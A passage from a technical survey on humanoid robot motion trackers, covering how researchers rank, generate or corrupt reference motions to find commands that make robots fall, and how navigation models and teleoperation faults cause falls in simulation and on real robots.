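| A network trained to predict future reward | 85% | 86% |
| Simulated attempts in a learned model of physics | 93% | 91% |
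| How unusual the motion is | 23% | 81% |
| Random order | 7% | 50% |

Ranking motions by disagreement is most useful at the top of the list, where it finds failures almost as well as the learned physics model. Ranking them by how unusual they are works much less well, as fewer than a quarter of the most unusual 2% failed.

A low score is poor evidence that a motion is safe. The top 5% of clips in the ranking contained only half of the failures, and clips with low disagreement but unusual motions still failed 6.1% of the time, close to the average for the whole library.

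#### How much time it saves

Scoring 1,000 clips took 88 seconds. *OneSteer* reports that this is 11 to 28 times faster than running the five simulated attempts per clip that Ma and colleagues use. It is 2.4 times faster than running a single attempt per clip with the simulator started only once.

At these speeds, scoring the 7,884 clips would take about 12 minutes, while simulating each once would take 28. Scoring would miss half the failures, and few engineers would accept that to save 16 minutes. The saving matters more for a library as large as SONIC's, which has 317,189 clips. On one graphics card, scoring those clips would take about 8 hours, simulating each once would take 19 hours, and simulating each five times would take roughly 85 hours. However, SONIC's tracker does not generate plans from noise, so this score would not work on it without changes.

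### Training on the predicted failures

*OneSteer* also tests whether the ranking helps repair the tracker. The experiment held out some groups of skills for a later test and excluded clips whose names indicated that they involved objects. From the rest, it took 329 high-scoring clips, only 187 of which had failed in the earlier replay.

Half of the simulated robots then practised these clips for 8,000 rounds. The other half practised 16,000 clips from the wider library and were penalised for behaving differently from the original tracker. For comparison, other trackers had the same training with 329 clips chosen in different ways.

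One test replayed 7,788 library clips, of which the original tracker had failed 501. Another used 110 failed clips from the excluded groups of skills. Each method's results are averages over three training runs, except for the original tracker, which was only rerun on the clips.

| How the 329 clips were chosen | Earlier failures fixed | Success on the 110 held-out failures |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.2% | 24.5% |
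| At random from the whole library | 26.9% | 34.8% |
| At random from the scored clips | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Predicted future reward | 41.2% | 37.9% |
| Learned model of physics | 46.3% | 43.0% |
| Disagreement among plans | 48.3% | 47.9% |
| Failures in one simulated attempt per clip | 50.7% | 46.4% |

The original tracker completed almost a quarter of the 110 held-out failures just by trying them again (first row), which shows how much chance contributes. Extra training on random clips raised that share further, so choosing clips by disagreement accounts for only about 12 percentage points of the 48% completion rate.

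Choosing clips by disagreement worked about as well as choosing clips that had failed in simulation. The differences between the last two rows are within the variation between training runs. This suggests the ranking is accurate enough for choosing what to practise, though it would be a poor way to list every failure.

The 110 clips were held out only from the fine-tuning, which excluded their groups of skills. The original tracker had already trained on those groups, so the result shows that practising some failed motions helps with other failed motions from the original library, but not how the tracker would handle an entirely new kind of movement.

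Fixing the tracker's failures on some motions may have caused new failures on others. After training on the high-disagreement clips, the tracker failed on 1.8% of the library clips it had previously completed. In a repeat test without further training, it failed on 0.8% of such clips by chance. Overall, the failure rate on the library fell from 6.4% to 5.0%.

The disagreement score fell by only about 7%, although the tracker now completed almost half of the motions it had failed before. *OneSteer* suggests that much of the improvement came from the network that carries out the plans. A developer who used the score to measure progress would therefore have missed most of the improvement.

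### Motions that are not in the library

Even a perfect ranking can only put the existing clips in a better order. If L is the library and B is the full set of motions that a command source might issue, then

max over c in L of Pr[fall | c] ≤ max over c in B of Pr[fall | c]

Some motions outside the library may be much more dangerous than any in it, and testing every clip in the library a thousand times would not find them.

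Test results can depend heavily on the library of motions. Zhang and colleagues tested the public version of SONIC on 800 clips from 100STYLE, a collection in which one actor moves in 100 styles. SONIC completed 744 of them, or 93.0%, compared with 99.6% of its own held-out clips. The failure rate was about 17 times higher, even though the 100STYLE clips showed only walking and running. Part of the difference could come from how the motions were converted or from the failure rule, which also included a limit on tilt.

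Libraries also lack most of the transitions that occur in real use. A replay normally starts with the robot already in the clip's first pose, but in operation a new motion can replace the old one at any moment. Luo and colleagues blend each new plan into the previous one over 0.16 seconds, which creates a short motion that no performer recorded. With 7,884 clips, there are about 62 million ways to follow one clip with another, not counting the choice of when to switch.

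A robot that completes a turn at normal speed may fall when the clip is played 20% faster, or when its arms follow a different recording. The performers also had human feet, muscles and reflexes, so they had no reason to record the movements hardest for a G1.

Replaying the library is still a sensible first step, because the clips that fail show where to search next. Exploring variations on those clips requires a generator that can create new, harder motions.

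## Generating new motions to expose a tracker's limits

A motion generator can supply movements that no performer has recorded. Many current generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random numbers and turn them, step by step, into a motion that fits a text prompt. Changing the prompt or the random numbers changes the motion, so a search can vary either.

Researchers mostly use motion generators to make training data for trackers. No published study appears to search directly for reference motions that make a humanoid fall. The methods needed for such a search exist, though, and the experiments that produced them suggest what could go wrong with it.

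### Prompts that get harder

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Closed-Loop Motion Synthesis for Scaling the Capabilities of Humanoid Control*, built a loop called CLAIMS, which generates harder motions as a tracker improves:

1. A language model fills in templates for difficult actions in martial arts, dance, combat, sports and gymnastics. Each prompt combines a basic action, a sequence, technical details and a speed. A dance prompt might ask for a chain of leaps with a triple pirouette at a steady tempo.
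2. A pretrained diffusion model turns each prompt into a motion.
3. One check removes motions in which the body floats or sinks, based on the height of its root joint. A vision-language model then checks that the motion matches the prompt.
4. The tracker trains on the motions that pass.
5. The loop measures how closely the tracker follows them, and two vision-language models rate their difficulty.
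6. Another language model uses these results to write the next prompts, which get harder once the tracker has mastered the current motions.

The tracker controlled a simulated human character, not a model of a real robot. Xu and colleagues tested it on 2,201 clips from other collections, including 1,320 of dance and 663 of martial arts. A tracker trained on AMASS failed on 41.7% of the clips. After an initial round and six more rounds of CLAIMS, the failure rate dropped to 23.1%, which is about 410 fewer failed clips.

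Most of this improvement did not depend on the feedback. Xu and colleagues also trained a tracker once on 1,400 clips, the same number the loop had used in total, generated from prompts drawn at random from the same templates. The last row below shows this tracker's results averaged over all the clips.

| Training data | Success on the 2,201 clips |
|---|---|
| AMASS | 58.3% |
| CLAIMS, initial round | 55.9% |
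| CLAIMS, three rounds later | 72.4% |
| CLAIMS, six rounds later | 76.9% |
| 1,400 generated clips without feedback | 74.7% |

Feedback accounts for about 2 of the 19 percentage points gained over AMASS. Even that is uncertain, because success dipped slightly in two of the six later rounds, and the tracker trained without feedback did better on one of the four collections.

After three rounds, the loop did equally well on average without the vision-language models' ratings of how hard a motion looked, but success dropped to 67.7% without the tracking measurements. An adversary could therefore probably do without the ratings.

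The generated motions became harder to track. PHC+, a pretrained tracker that was not used in the loop, completed 75.3% of the initial motions and 53.6% of the final ones. The only physical check was on the height of the root joint, so the final motions that PHC+ failed to complete could be difficult, or they could require speeds or forces that are impossible for the simulated character.

CLAIMS also does not search for the smallest change that causes a failure. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) comes closer by searching for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail to grasp or insert it. Failures caused by small changes are easier to diagnose. If a humanoid completes a turn but falls when its arms are 5 cm higher, an engineer knows to investigate the arm position, whereas a failed triple pirouette could have many causes.

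### Rewarding motions the tracker can follow

In *GENTRACK*, Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a generator with the opposite aim, to produce motions that a tracker can execute. The generator first learns from 357,472 captioned motions retargeted to the G1, then improves in rounds together with a tracker.

In each round, the generator produces several motions for the same prompt. The tracker from the previous round attempts them in simulation, and each motion receives a penalty:

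S = (1 − c) + [e_j]₂ + [e_t/0.5]₂ + 0.5 [e_d/0.5]₂ + 2·1_fall

Here c is the fraction of the motion that the robot completes, and e_j is the largest joint error in radians. The robot's average distance from its intended path in metres is e_t, and e_d is the error in how far it travels overall. The notation [x]₂ means x capped at 2. The last term adds 2 if the robot falls when the reference motion does not include a fall.

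The generator's reward is −S. Training compares motions generated from the same prompt and makes those with higher rewards more likely. The tracker then trains on equal amounts of recorded and generated motion, and the next round begins.

This reward could make the generator produce only slow, small movements. To limit that, the method penalises the generator for departing from its original version and regularly retrains it on the original captioned motions.

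Ling and colleagues had each generator produce motions for 1,024 prompts, then tested the motions on the same frozen copy of SONIC. They counted an attempt as successful if the pelvis stayed within 0.25 m of its reference height. They used a separate model to measure how often motions could be matched to their own prompts.

| Generator | SONIC's success | Motions matched to their prompts |
|---|---|---|
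| Original | 92.6% | 77.4% |
| Trained only on motions that a fixed tracker completed | 97.0% | 77.1% |
| Rewarded by a fixed tracker | 90.9% | 76.7% |
| GenTrack, trained with SONIC | 94.4% | 78.3% |
| GenTrack, trained with another tracker, ProtoMotions | 93.6% | 78.2% |
| The ProtoMotions version without either limit on drift | 94.6% | 74.9% |

Removing both limits raised SONIC's success rate by about one point, but the motions became less varied and matched their prompts less often. Departing from the prompts had made the generator's task easier.

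Ling and colleagues say the second generator in the table also drifted toward easy motions. The evidence for this is weaker, because that generator's motions matched their prompts almost as often as the original generator's and were nearly as varied.

SONIC was identical in every row. It failed on 76 motions from the original generator and 57 from the one trained with SONIC, because that training made the motions easier for it to execute. A generator trained to suit a tracker is therefore a poor source of safety tests for that tracker.

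The tracker, SONIC, improved only slightly. Its success rate rose from 47.2% to 48.0% on Wild-G1, a held-out set of varied motions, and from 85% to 90% on LAFAN1, a smaller motion collection. The LAFAN1 gain matches a change from 34 to 36 clips out of 40.

SONIC's original result on Wild-G1 may be more useful for finding failures. The same tracker had completed 99.6% of the held-out clips in its developers' own test. Another G1 tracker, Humanoid-GPT, completed 71.4% of Wild-G1, so it must have completed at least 24% of all Wild-G1 motions that SONIC failed. This suggests that the robot could perform many of those motions, but does not prove it, because the completion rule checks only pelvis height and Humanoid-GPT often drifted far from the reference path.

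### Reversing the reward

A researcher could turn GenTrack's generator into an adversary by freezing the tracker and rewarding the generator with +S instead of −S. Because the method compares only motions made from the same prompt, training would push the generator toward the most harmful version of an ordinary request, such as turning around and waving, but would not reward it for replacing that request with a backflip.

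But S is a poor measure of danger. The three tracking errors can add up to 5 points, while a fall adds 2, plus at most 1 if it ends the motion early. If the reference moves away while the robot stands in place, the motion could score 5 without a fall. The adversary might therefore learn to cause bad tracking, as the zero-sum adversary for the four-legged robot did.

Impossible motions would also score well. The generator could speed up a sideways step until no motor could produce it, and the tracker would fail every time. GenTrack removes only malformed motions and those that need missing scenery, so it would keep this one. The limits on drift would help keep the motion human-like, but people can make many motions that a G1 cannot.

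As before, the remedy is to subtract the score of a stronger controller ρ on the same motion q:

R(q) = S_π(q) − S_ρ(q)

where π is the tracker under test. An impossible motion should then score close to zero. The weights in S would still need to change so that falls count for more than tracking errors.

Even a well-designed reward may not produce the intended motions. In GenTrack's tests, SONIC completed motions from the generator rewarded by a fixed tracker slightly less often than motions from the original generator. Anyone who reverses the reward should therefore count falls directly.

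### How corrupted references affect a tracker

An adversary might also simply add jitter or foot sliding to the reference motion. These faults already occur in captured and generated motion, and can do a lot of harm without any search.

In *RoboForge*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) damaged AMASS motions with jitter, foot sliding, over-smoothing and drift. They then retargeted the motions and gave them to BeyondMimic's tracker. Its success rate dropped from 89.51% to 62.46%, and its average position error rose from 28 to 46 mm.

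Yuan and colleagues report one result for all four kinds of damage together, so it is unclear which was most harmful. The damage was also large, moving the motions an average of 18 cm from the originals. Nobody chose it to exploit this particular tracker, so a search over the same kinds of damage could probably find worse cases.

RoboForge repairs references in three stages:

1. **Human motion.** A diffusion model marks the frames that look corrupted and regenerates only those segments, using the clean frames around them as context.
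2. **Contacts.** After retargeting, the method stops planted feet from sliding or twisting and moves colliding body parts away from each other.
3. **Dynamics.** A search tries many sequences of joint targets in a physics simulator. It keeps those that follow the motion best and samples more closely around them. The movement that the simulated robot actually performs becomes the new reference.

The tracker's success rate was 94.32% on the repaired motions, higher than on the undamaged ones. This is plausible because ordinary retargeted motions also contain faults, which RoboForge fixes. However, the repaired motions still differed from the originals by about 4 cm on average, so the result does not show that the tracker could follow the original motions equally well.

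Yuan and colleagues tested the three stages by adding them one at a time to the undamaged motions. Repairing the human motion made tracking more accurate but raised the success rate only from 89.5% to 90.1%. Repairing contacts raised it to 93.8%, and the dynamics stage raised it to 96.2%. Most of the failures that RoboForge prevented on these motions therefore came from retargeting or from the robot's physical limits. Three other trackers improved by 8 to 11 percentage points without retraining.

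The dynamics stage also shows that the repaired motion is possible, because the simulated robot has already performed it, but not whether the original is. The original may be impossible, or the search may have failed to find a way to perform it. In one example, the search could not complete a fast motion when it kept sampling equally widely, but it completed the motion in simulation when it gradually narrowed its sampling. A real robot then performed the motion.

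### Raw and physically consistent references

In the *OmniTrack* experiments, Li and colleagues compared raw LAFAN1 references with versions that a simulated G1 had performed. They trained trackers on 5, 20 or all 40 clips and tested them with random pushes to the robot's pelvis. A trial failed if the pelvis or the end of a limb was more than 0.25 m from the correct height.

| Clips used | Success with raw references | Success with physically consistent references |
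|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| 20 | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| 40 | 88.2% | 92.6% |

The physically consistent references also reduced the position error from 51 mm to 45 mm with all 40 clips. Li and colleagues measured both errors against the raw motions, so the error did not fall merely because the reference motions had changed.

When the library grew, the success rate dropped by 5.5 points with physically consistent references and by 6.9 points with raw references. The paper describes the result with physically consistent references as stable, despite the drop. Cleaner references helped, but more varied motions were still harder to learn.

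Each tracker received the same type of reference in training and in testing, so the result has two possible causes. Training on cleaner references may have improved the tracker's balance, or those references may simply have been safer to follow during the test. Testing both trackers on both types of reference could distinguish these explanations. It would also show whether training on clean motions makes a tracker more fragile when it receives a flawed one.

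### Trackers that learn to correct a generator

A tracker can also learn to cope with a generator's mistakes. In *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a tracker separately on about an hour of motion. They then froze the generator and continued training the tracker on its output, over a wider range of obstacles. The robot then succeeded more often at climbing up and down, vaulting, and going up and down stairs.

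The extra practice on obstacles may explain part of this improvement. The tracker also learned to deviate from the reference. When the robot was badly placed to climb a box, it sometimes walked around the box to reach its goal. Zhang and colleagues compare the tracker to a filter that suppresses unsafe parts of a motion. Such a tracker would be harder for an adversary to topple, but staying upright would not show that it could follow the commands.

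The same study also shows that an ordinary reference motion can become dangerous on terrain it wasn't made for. Using a fixed motion for climbing a 50 cm box, the robot succeeded in 99.8% of trials on boxes of that height but only 23% on an 80 cm box. With new motions generated for the higher box, it succeeded in 96.2% of trials, so it was physically capable of the climb.

### A proposed search for dangerous reference motions

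The design proposed below combines these methods. It starts with a motion q₀ that the tracker completes reliably and looks for the smallest realistic change that makes the robot fall. *OneSteer*'s ranking of existing clips could help choose motions that are already close to the tracker's limits.

Let G be a motion generator, y a prompt and z the random numbers that the generator turns into a motion. The search solves

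min over z of D(G(y, z), q₀)

subject to

Pr[fall under π] ≥ 0.8 and Pr[fall under ρ] ≤ 0.1

where D measures the difference between two motions, π is the tracker under test and ρ is the witness, which must also stay close to the new motion. The two probabilities are examples, and the researchers should fix them before the search begins.

#### Staying close to realistic motion

The generator keeps the search close to movements a person might make. *PhysibleMDM* (2026) optimises the random numbers of a motion diffusion model, but does so to make its motions more feasible. It reduced a measure of physics violations in the motions by about 69%, so some violations remained. One optimisation took about 75 minutes, so a search that needs thousands of them would be slow.

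There can also be as many random numbers as there are numbers in the motion itself. GenTrack uses 38 numbers per frame, so a two-second motion at 30 frames per second takes 2,280. RoboForge avoids a similar problem by changing the joint targets at only a few moments and interpolating between them. With five such moments, a search over 29 joints would choose 145 numbers.

#### Setting the budget

SONIC was trained with random errors of up to 0.1 radian in its target joint angles, so 0.1 radian is a natural first limit for the search. A fall caused by errors within that limit would show that training on random errors had left SONIC vulnerable to the worst combination of small errors.

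The budget also has to limit how fast the change varies. If a joint target moves back and forth by 0.1 radian each way once per second, its peak acceleration is about 4 rad/s². At ten times per second, a change of the same size is just severe jitter, with a peak acceleration of about 395 rad/s².

The search could also limit how long the change lasts. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained a G1 adversary and penalized it for every step on which it attacked. They argue that constant attacks waste effort on moments when the robot is stable and teach the controller to be overcautious. *Keep On Going* (2026), the published version of that study, reports that training against this adversary cut tracking errors by 32%. A similar penalty would push a reference search to find the half-second when a change is most likely to make the robot fall.

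#### Running the tracker

Every candidate motion needs full simulations with the tracker in control, from several starting states and with some random variation. With 64 candidates, five starts for each and 50 rounds, the search would need 16,000 runs. At two seconds each, that is about nine hours of simulated movement, which is practical on a graphics card that simulates thousands of robots at once.

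A learned model of the robot's physics could speed this up by predicting which changes will have the greatest effect. But *Trust What Repeats* (Dang and Edelkamp, 2026) used such a model to predict how small changes to a G1 tracker's actions would affect its performance, and found that the largest predicted effects were the least reliable. The simulator produced 94% of the predicted effect when that effect was below the median, but only 1% when it was more than 30 times the median.

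The same problem could affect changes to a reference motion, and an adversary favours the changes with the largest predicted effects. The search should therefore use the model only to propose candidates, then run them in the simulator to check whether the robot falls.

The search should also rerun the best motion it finds about 100 times with new random variation. Otherwise it may pick a motion that caused several falls by chance.

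#### Checking that the motion was possible

*BRIDGE* (2026) includes a practical test of whether a motion is feasible. To compare possible robot designs, it fine-tunes a copy of a general controller for each motion. It counts the motion as feasible only if the robot stays stable, finishes the motion and keeps its tracking error below a set limit. Passing this test is strong evidence that a motion is feasible.

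| What happens to the new motion | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The tracker falls, but the witness follows closely | The tracker has a weakness |
| The tracker falls, and the witness stays up only by departing from the motion | The motion may be impossible at the required accuracy |
| Both fall | Undecided, unless a calculation of forces or torques rules the motion out |

Training the witness would probably take longer than the search, because each motion needs its own training run. Researchers could save time by fine-tuning a witness only for motions that still cause falls when repeated. RoboForge's search over joint targets is an alternative that needs no training, but it is a weaker witness because it uses the robot's exact state from the simulator.

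Finally, researchers should compare the search with random motions from the same generator, using the same budget and number of simulations. If random motions cause as many confirmed falls, the optimisation adds nothing. Researchers could also plant a weakness, for example by training a tracker without any deep crouches, and check whether the search finds it.

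## Commands issued by AI models and human operators

A search can find commands that make a robot fall, but it does not measure how often a robot in use will receive such commands, which depends on their source. AI models and human operators do not try to make the robot fall, but some of their mistaken commands may resemble those an adversary would choose.

The best evidence would be many hours of logs that record every command and the cause of every fall. Two simulated benchmarks count falls but do not sort them by cause. Studies of VLAs and teleoperation often count only missed targets or unfinished tasks.

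### Four navigation models on four humanoids

Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *HumanoidVLN*, tested AI models that guide a robot through a building using camera images and a written instruction. They ran four models on four simulated humanoids: the Unitree G1, the taller Unitree H1 and two in-house robots called Internal-A and Internal-B. Each model attempted the same 933 episodes on each robot, with a median route length of about 10 m.

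Each robot has its own learned tracker. A path follower converts the navigation model's output into velocity and heading commands for the tracker. Three of the models output one of four actions (go forward, turn left, turn right or stop). The fourth, DualVLN, outputs continuous velocities and uses a different path follower.

An episode counts as a fall if the robot's base drops by at least half the robot's height, and either drops faster than 1.2 m/s or stays down for two seconds. A drop of 35–50% of its height also counts if it is faster than 1.5 m/s. This rule excludes ordinary crouching, but it could miss a robot that topples onto a tabletop. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a fall.

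| Navigation model | G1 | H1 | Internal-A | Internal-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVILA | 7.9% | 71.0% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| StreamVLN | 9.5% | 64.5% | 2.7% | 7.9% |
| DualVLN | 5.5% | 27.1% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| JanusVLN | 7.4% | 30.8% | 2.8% | 10.0% |

These percentages correspond to 2,495 falls in 14,928 episodes, and the H1 had 1,804 of those falls. The other three robots fell in 6.2% of their episodes, which would be far too often for a robot in someone's home.

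#### The robot and its tracker

The H1 is the tallest of the four robots and has ten leg joints, while the others have twelve. It also has a different tracker, so Pham and colleagues cannot say how much each difference contributed to its falls.

An earlier benchmark, *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the H1's body is not the main cause of its falls. It also simulated an H1 with a learned tracker, and with most navigation models the robot fell in 9–23% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings. Its rule counts falls more readily, since a sideways tilt of more than 15 degrees is enough to count as one. The buildings and most of the models were different, but an H1 can evidently navigate indoors with far fewer falls than it had with NaVILA or StreamVLN.

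#### The navigation model

On the H1, NaVILA and JanusVLN used the same tracker, the same type of path follower and the same instructions. The robot fell in 662 episodes with NaVILA and 287 with JanusVLN, so the model's output affects how often the robot falls.

The robot may have fallen more often with NaVILA because NaVILA steered it into more furniture or kept it walking for longer, not because it issued more dangerous velocities. On the H1, NaVILA came within 3 m of the goal in 37% of episodes but stopped there in only 22%, and a robot that walks past its goal has more time to fall. Missed stops can't be the whole explanation, because StreamVLN had fewer of them (it came within 3 m in 21% of episodes and stopped there in 14%) and the robot fell almost as often.

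Which navigation model is safer also depends on the robot. Internal-B fell in 93 episodes with JanusVLN and 65 with NaVILA, whereas the H1 fell in more episodes with NaVILA. A developer therefore cannot assume that a navigation model approved on one humanoid will be equally safe on another.

#### Terrain and collisions

Pham and colleagues had a robot walk each route before adding it to the benchmark, and replaced any route that it could not complete stably. They do not report whether all four robots completed every route, and the navigation models often left the intended route anyway.

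The fall rates also do not separate falls after a collision from falls on open floor. To separate them, one could rerun each episode that ended in a fall, using the same velocity commands on an empty, flat floor. If the robot falls again, the commands and the tracker are enough to explain the fall. If it stays upright, an obstacle or the original floor probably contributed. Without this test, the fall rates are only upper limits on how often the velocity commands alone toppled the robot.

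### Collisions as a likely cause

Wang and colleagues removed routes with stairs, which their tracker could not handle reliably, and repaired holes in the scanned floors by hand. These changes should have prevented many falls caused by terrain. They show a robot colliding with something and then falling as a typical failure, but they do not count how many falls happened this way.

Their comparisons show that changing only the navigation model can prevent many falls. The table gives H1 fall rates before and after the navigation model received extra or different training, with the same tracker throughout. CMA, CMA-CLIP and RDP are small navigation models.

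| Change in the navigation model's training | Falls before | Falls after |
|---|---|---|
| CMA: data recorded while the robot walked, instead of data from idealised movement | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| CMA-CLIP: extra training in three synthetic homes, tested in seven others | 55.4% | 27.2% |
| RDP: the same extra training and test | 34.5% | 14.0% |

CMA-CLIP's improvement is especially clear because the robot also walked farther after the extra training, averaging 9.4 m instead of 6.5 m. It got stuck in 6% of episodes, down from 12%. Both changes are consistent with the model having learned to avoid obstacles, although the experiment does not prove this.

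Comparing the models' fall rates requires accounting for how far each one walked. A random baseline fell in fewer than 1% of episodes, but it moved only 11 cm on average. VLMaps, which plans routes on a map, had the highest fall rate of the models in the main comparison, 23%, but it walked 15.7 m per episode, so it fell about once every 68 m. One version of CMA fell in only 15% of episodes but walked 4.8 m per episode, so it fell about once every 31 m. The large model NaVid did better than both, falling once every 83 m.

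So ordinary navigation models cause falls, but probably often by sending the robot somewhere dangerous. An adversarial search over velocity commands on an empty floor would miss these falls, and a navigation benchmark might rarely produce the command sequences that such a search finds.

### A benchmark without balance

In *HumanCLAW*, Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vision-language model can choose sensible movements. They removed falls from the test because a fall would make it hard to tell a bad choice from a bad tracker.

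Every half-second, the model receives a first-person view from the simulated body and picks a skill, such as walking a certain distance, turning by a certain angle or sitting at a certain height. A motion generator produces the movement, and the simulator applies it directly to the body. Walls still stop the body and loose objects move when it hits them, but it cannot lose its balance.

The nine models performed poorly even without that risk. The best model, Gemini-3.1, found, reached and sat on the target in 16.8% of the 597 episodes that required sitting. Collisions occurred in 35–51% of steps, depending on the model. Some of those collisions could make a real humanoid fall.

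The test has no tracker, so it cannot identify dangerous combinations of a command and a tracker. For example, Siyao and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5 reversed its turning direction on about one step in five, or once every 2.5 seconds on average. In *HumanCLAW*, these reversals only make the movement less smooth, but they might make a robot with a real tracker fall. The Cassie robot described earlier fell when its speed command alternated at certain intermediate frequencies.

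Researchers could combine the two approaches by retargeting the recorded movements to a G1 and replaying them with a tracker in full physics to find which of the model's ordinary choices make the robot fall. The replay would be valid only until the robot's path differed noticeably from the original, because the model would then have seen different images and might have chosen different movements.

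### VLAs that control the whole body

A VLA that also controls the arms can make a wider range of mistakes. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *WholeBodyVLA*, studied one on a physical humanoid, the AgiBot X2. About ten times a second, the VLA issues arm angles, a standing height and a value of −1, 0 or 1 for each of forward, sideways and turning movement. A tracker running at 50 Hz moves the legs.

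Jiang and colleagues collected 50 failed attempts for each of four movements (walking forward, sidestepping, turning and squatting) and labelled the causes by hand. In the first three groups, most failures occurred because the robot stopped in slightly the wrong place or faced the wrong way, so it could not reach the object or basket. Severe collisions and stumbles were much less common.

They attribute stumbles to the tracker rather than the VLA. This may be right, since the VLA can choose from only a few walking commands, but the labels alone cannot prove it because every stumble involves both a command and the tracker's response to it. The analysis covers only failed attempts and does not count falls separately, so it gives no fall rate.

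The form of the command may matter too. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LeVERB* that models that predict explicit velocities or poses often produce jittery motion because some predictions are infeasible. Their model sends the tracker a learned code instead. The simulated robot completed 58.5% of tasks with their full training method and 7.5% with a simpler method that left the codes poorly organised.

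Xue and colleagues suspect that the simpler method often sent codes to the tracker that were unlike those it was trained on, but they did not measure how often this happened. They also counted completed tasks rather than falls, as did SONIC's comparison of motion tokens with explicit poses. Both results show that the interface affects whether a VLA succeeds, but not how often its commands make a robot fall.

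Bad commands can also come from deliberate interference. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes how manipulated camera images can lead an AI model to choose unsafe actions, but a changed action does not by itself show that a robot fell.

### Very low reaches and writing in the air

Some humanoid interfaces let an operator or a program set a path for just one part of the body. In *AnyBody*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 controller that accepts targets for any combination of the torso, wrists and ankles. Given only a path for the right wrist, for example, it computes how the rest of the body should move.

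On ordinary human motion, the controller succeeded at least 93.7% of the time in every combination that Li and colleagues tested, but it struggled with unusual paths that they drew by hand. The main examples were extremely low reaches, which were rare in its training data, and large letters written in the air, which were unlike anything in that data.

They then trained a small additional network for each task. It adjusts the code that the controller computes from the wrist path, while the network that turns this code into joint targets stays frozen.

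| Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing in the air | 0% | 97.9% |
| Reaching in open space | 54.7% | 97.1% |
| Reaching in a space with low clearance | 44.4% | 99.5% |
| Reaching into a container | 3.0% | 95.6% |

The writing paths were therefore physically feasible, at least in simulation. The frozen network could also produce the necessary movements, so the problem was mainly how the controller interpreted the wrist path. The comparison on the last two reaching tasks is less fair to the original controller, because the additional network also received the obstacles' positions.

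These results measure how accurately the controller followed commands, not how often the robot fell. The writing task, for example, required the wrist to stay within 5 cm of the path throughout. The commands the controller could not follow accurately would be good starting points for a search that counts falls.

### How teleoperation faults become jumps

A teleoperation system measures the operator's movements, retargets them to the robot and sends the result to the tracker. A fault at any stage can turn a smooth human movement into a sudden jump in the reference motion.

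If the system loses track of the operator's hand for 0.3 seconds while the hand is moving at 1 m/s, it may hold the last known position. When tracking returns, the target jumps 30 cm. If the tracker receives 50 commands a second, the hand appears to have moved at 15 m/s.

A constant delay doesn't create jumps, but it can make the operator overcorrect, for example by pulling the joystick back when the robot has already begun to slow down. A variable delay can create jumps directly. If no data arrives for 0.1 seconds and the system then skips to the newest pose, a hand moving at 1 m/s jumps 10 cm.

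The operator can also move suddenly, perhaps by stumbling or turning to answer someone. A person who lunges forward with one arm usually takes a step to stay balanced. If the system tracks only the head and hands, it sends the robot the arm movement without the step. In the earlier example, a forward reach lasting 0.3 seconds already required the ground to push up at a point beyond the robot's toes.

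Finally, retargeting can make the robot's joint targets jump even when the operator moves smoothly. Different elbow positions can put the hand in the same place, and the software may switch from one to another between frames. The shoulder and elbow targets may then change a lot while the hand target barely changes.

The effect on the robot depends partly on the tracker's design. The tracker in *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction a to each joint angle in the reference:

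q_target = q_ref + a

If the reference jumps by Δq, the joint's torque immediately changes by K_p Δq unless the network cancels the jump with an opposite correction. For example, with a stiffness K_p of 40 newton-metres per radian, a jump of half a radian adds 20 newton-metres. In SONIC, the reference reaches the joints only through the network, so the network can smooth out a jump if it has learned to.

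#### Tests with imperfect references

Ma and colleagues compared their tracker with two others, GMT and Any2Track, on motion capture and on motions estimated from public videos. Video estimates are noisier, and none of the trackers had been trained on this set. A trial failed if the robot's root height differed from the reference by more than 0.2 m.

| Tracker | Success on motion capture | Success on motions from video |
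|---|---|---|
| GMT | 84.6% | 72.4% |
| Any2Track | 89.2% | 54.3% |
| The tracker by Ma and colleagues | 98.3% | 94.6% |

The new tracker must have completed at least 88% of the video motions that Any2Track failed, so most of those motions were feasible within the height limit. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the movements also differed.

Another test added random errors to a dance that all three trackers had been trained on. At the basic noise level, the errors reached 0.5 m/s in horizontal velocity and 0.1 radian in each joint angle. GMT and Any2Track struggled once the errors were more than twice that level, while the new tracker stayed stable at 15 times that level.

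That is impressive, but random errors are easier to filter than many teleoperation faults. The new tracker looks at 21 frames of the reference at once, so errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, but after a loss of tracking, all the new frames may be shifted in the same direction. A better test would freeze the reference for a fraction of a second and then let it jump.

Ma and colleagues also operated a real G1 with a virtual-reality system and a motion-capture suit. They describe live teleoperation as much noisier than recorded motion because of sensor drift, delay and inconsistent operators. The robot crawled, kicked high and squatted deeply without needing a manual reset. Ma and colleagues do not report the number of trials or total operating time, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from these demonstrations.

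### Blaming the operator's command for a fall

As described earlier, the physical Digit fell when an operator moved the joystick rapidly. A firmware update seems to have stopped the falls, so the combination of the operator's commands and the old controller probably caused them.

A video of a humanoid falling while someone holds a controller is much weaker evidence that a command caused the fall. The robot may have slipped, overheated a motor or lost its radio connection, or the software may have distorted a reasonable command from the operator. Viewers can usually see the robot's last movement but not the command it received, so any explanation based only on the video is a guess.

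To establish why a robot fell, investigators need timestamped records of the operator's input, the command that reached the tracker and the robot's sensor readings. They can then replay the command in simulation from the same starting state, with and without the suspected sudden change. If the robot falls only with the change, the change is probably the cause. Comparing the operator's input with the tracker's input would then show whether the operator or the software introduced it.

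## Checks placed between the command and the tracker

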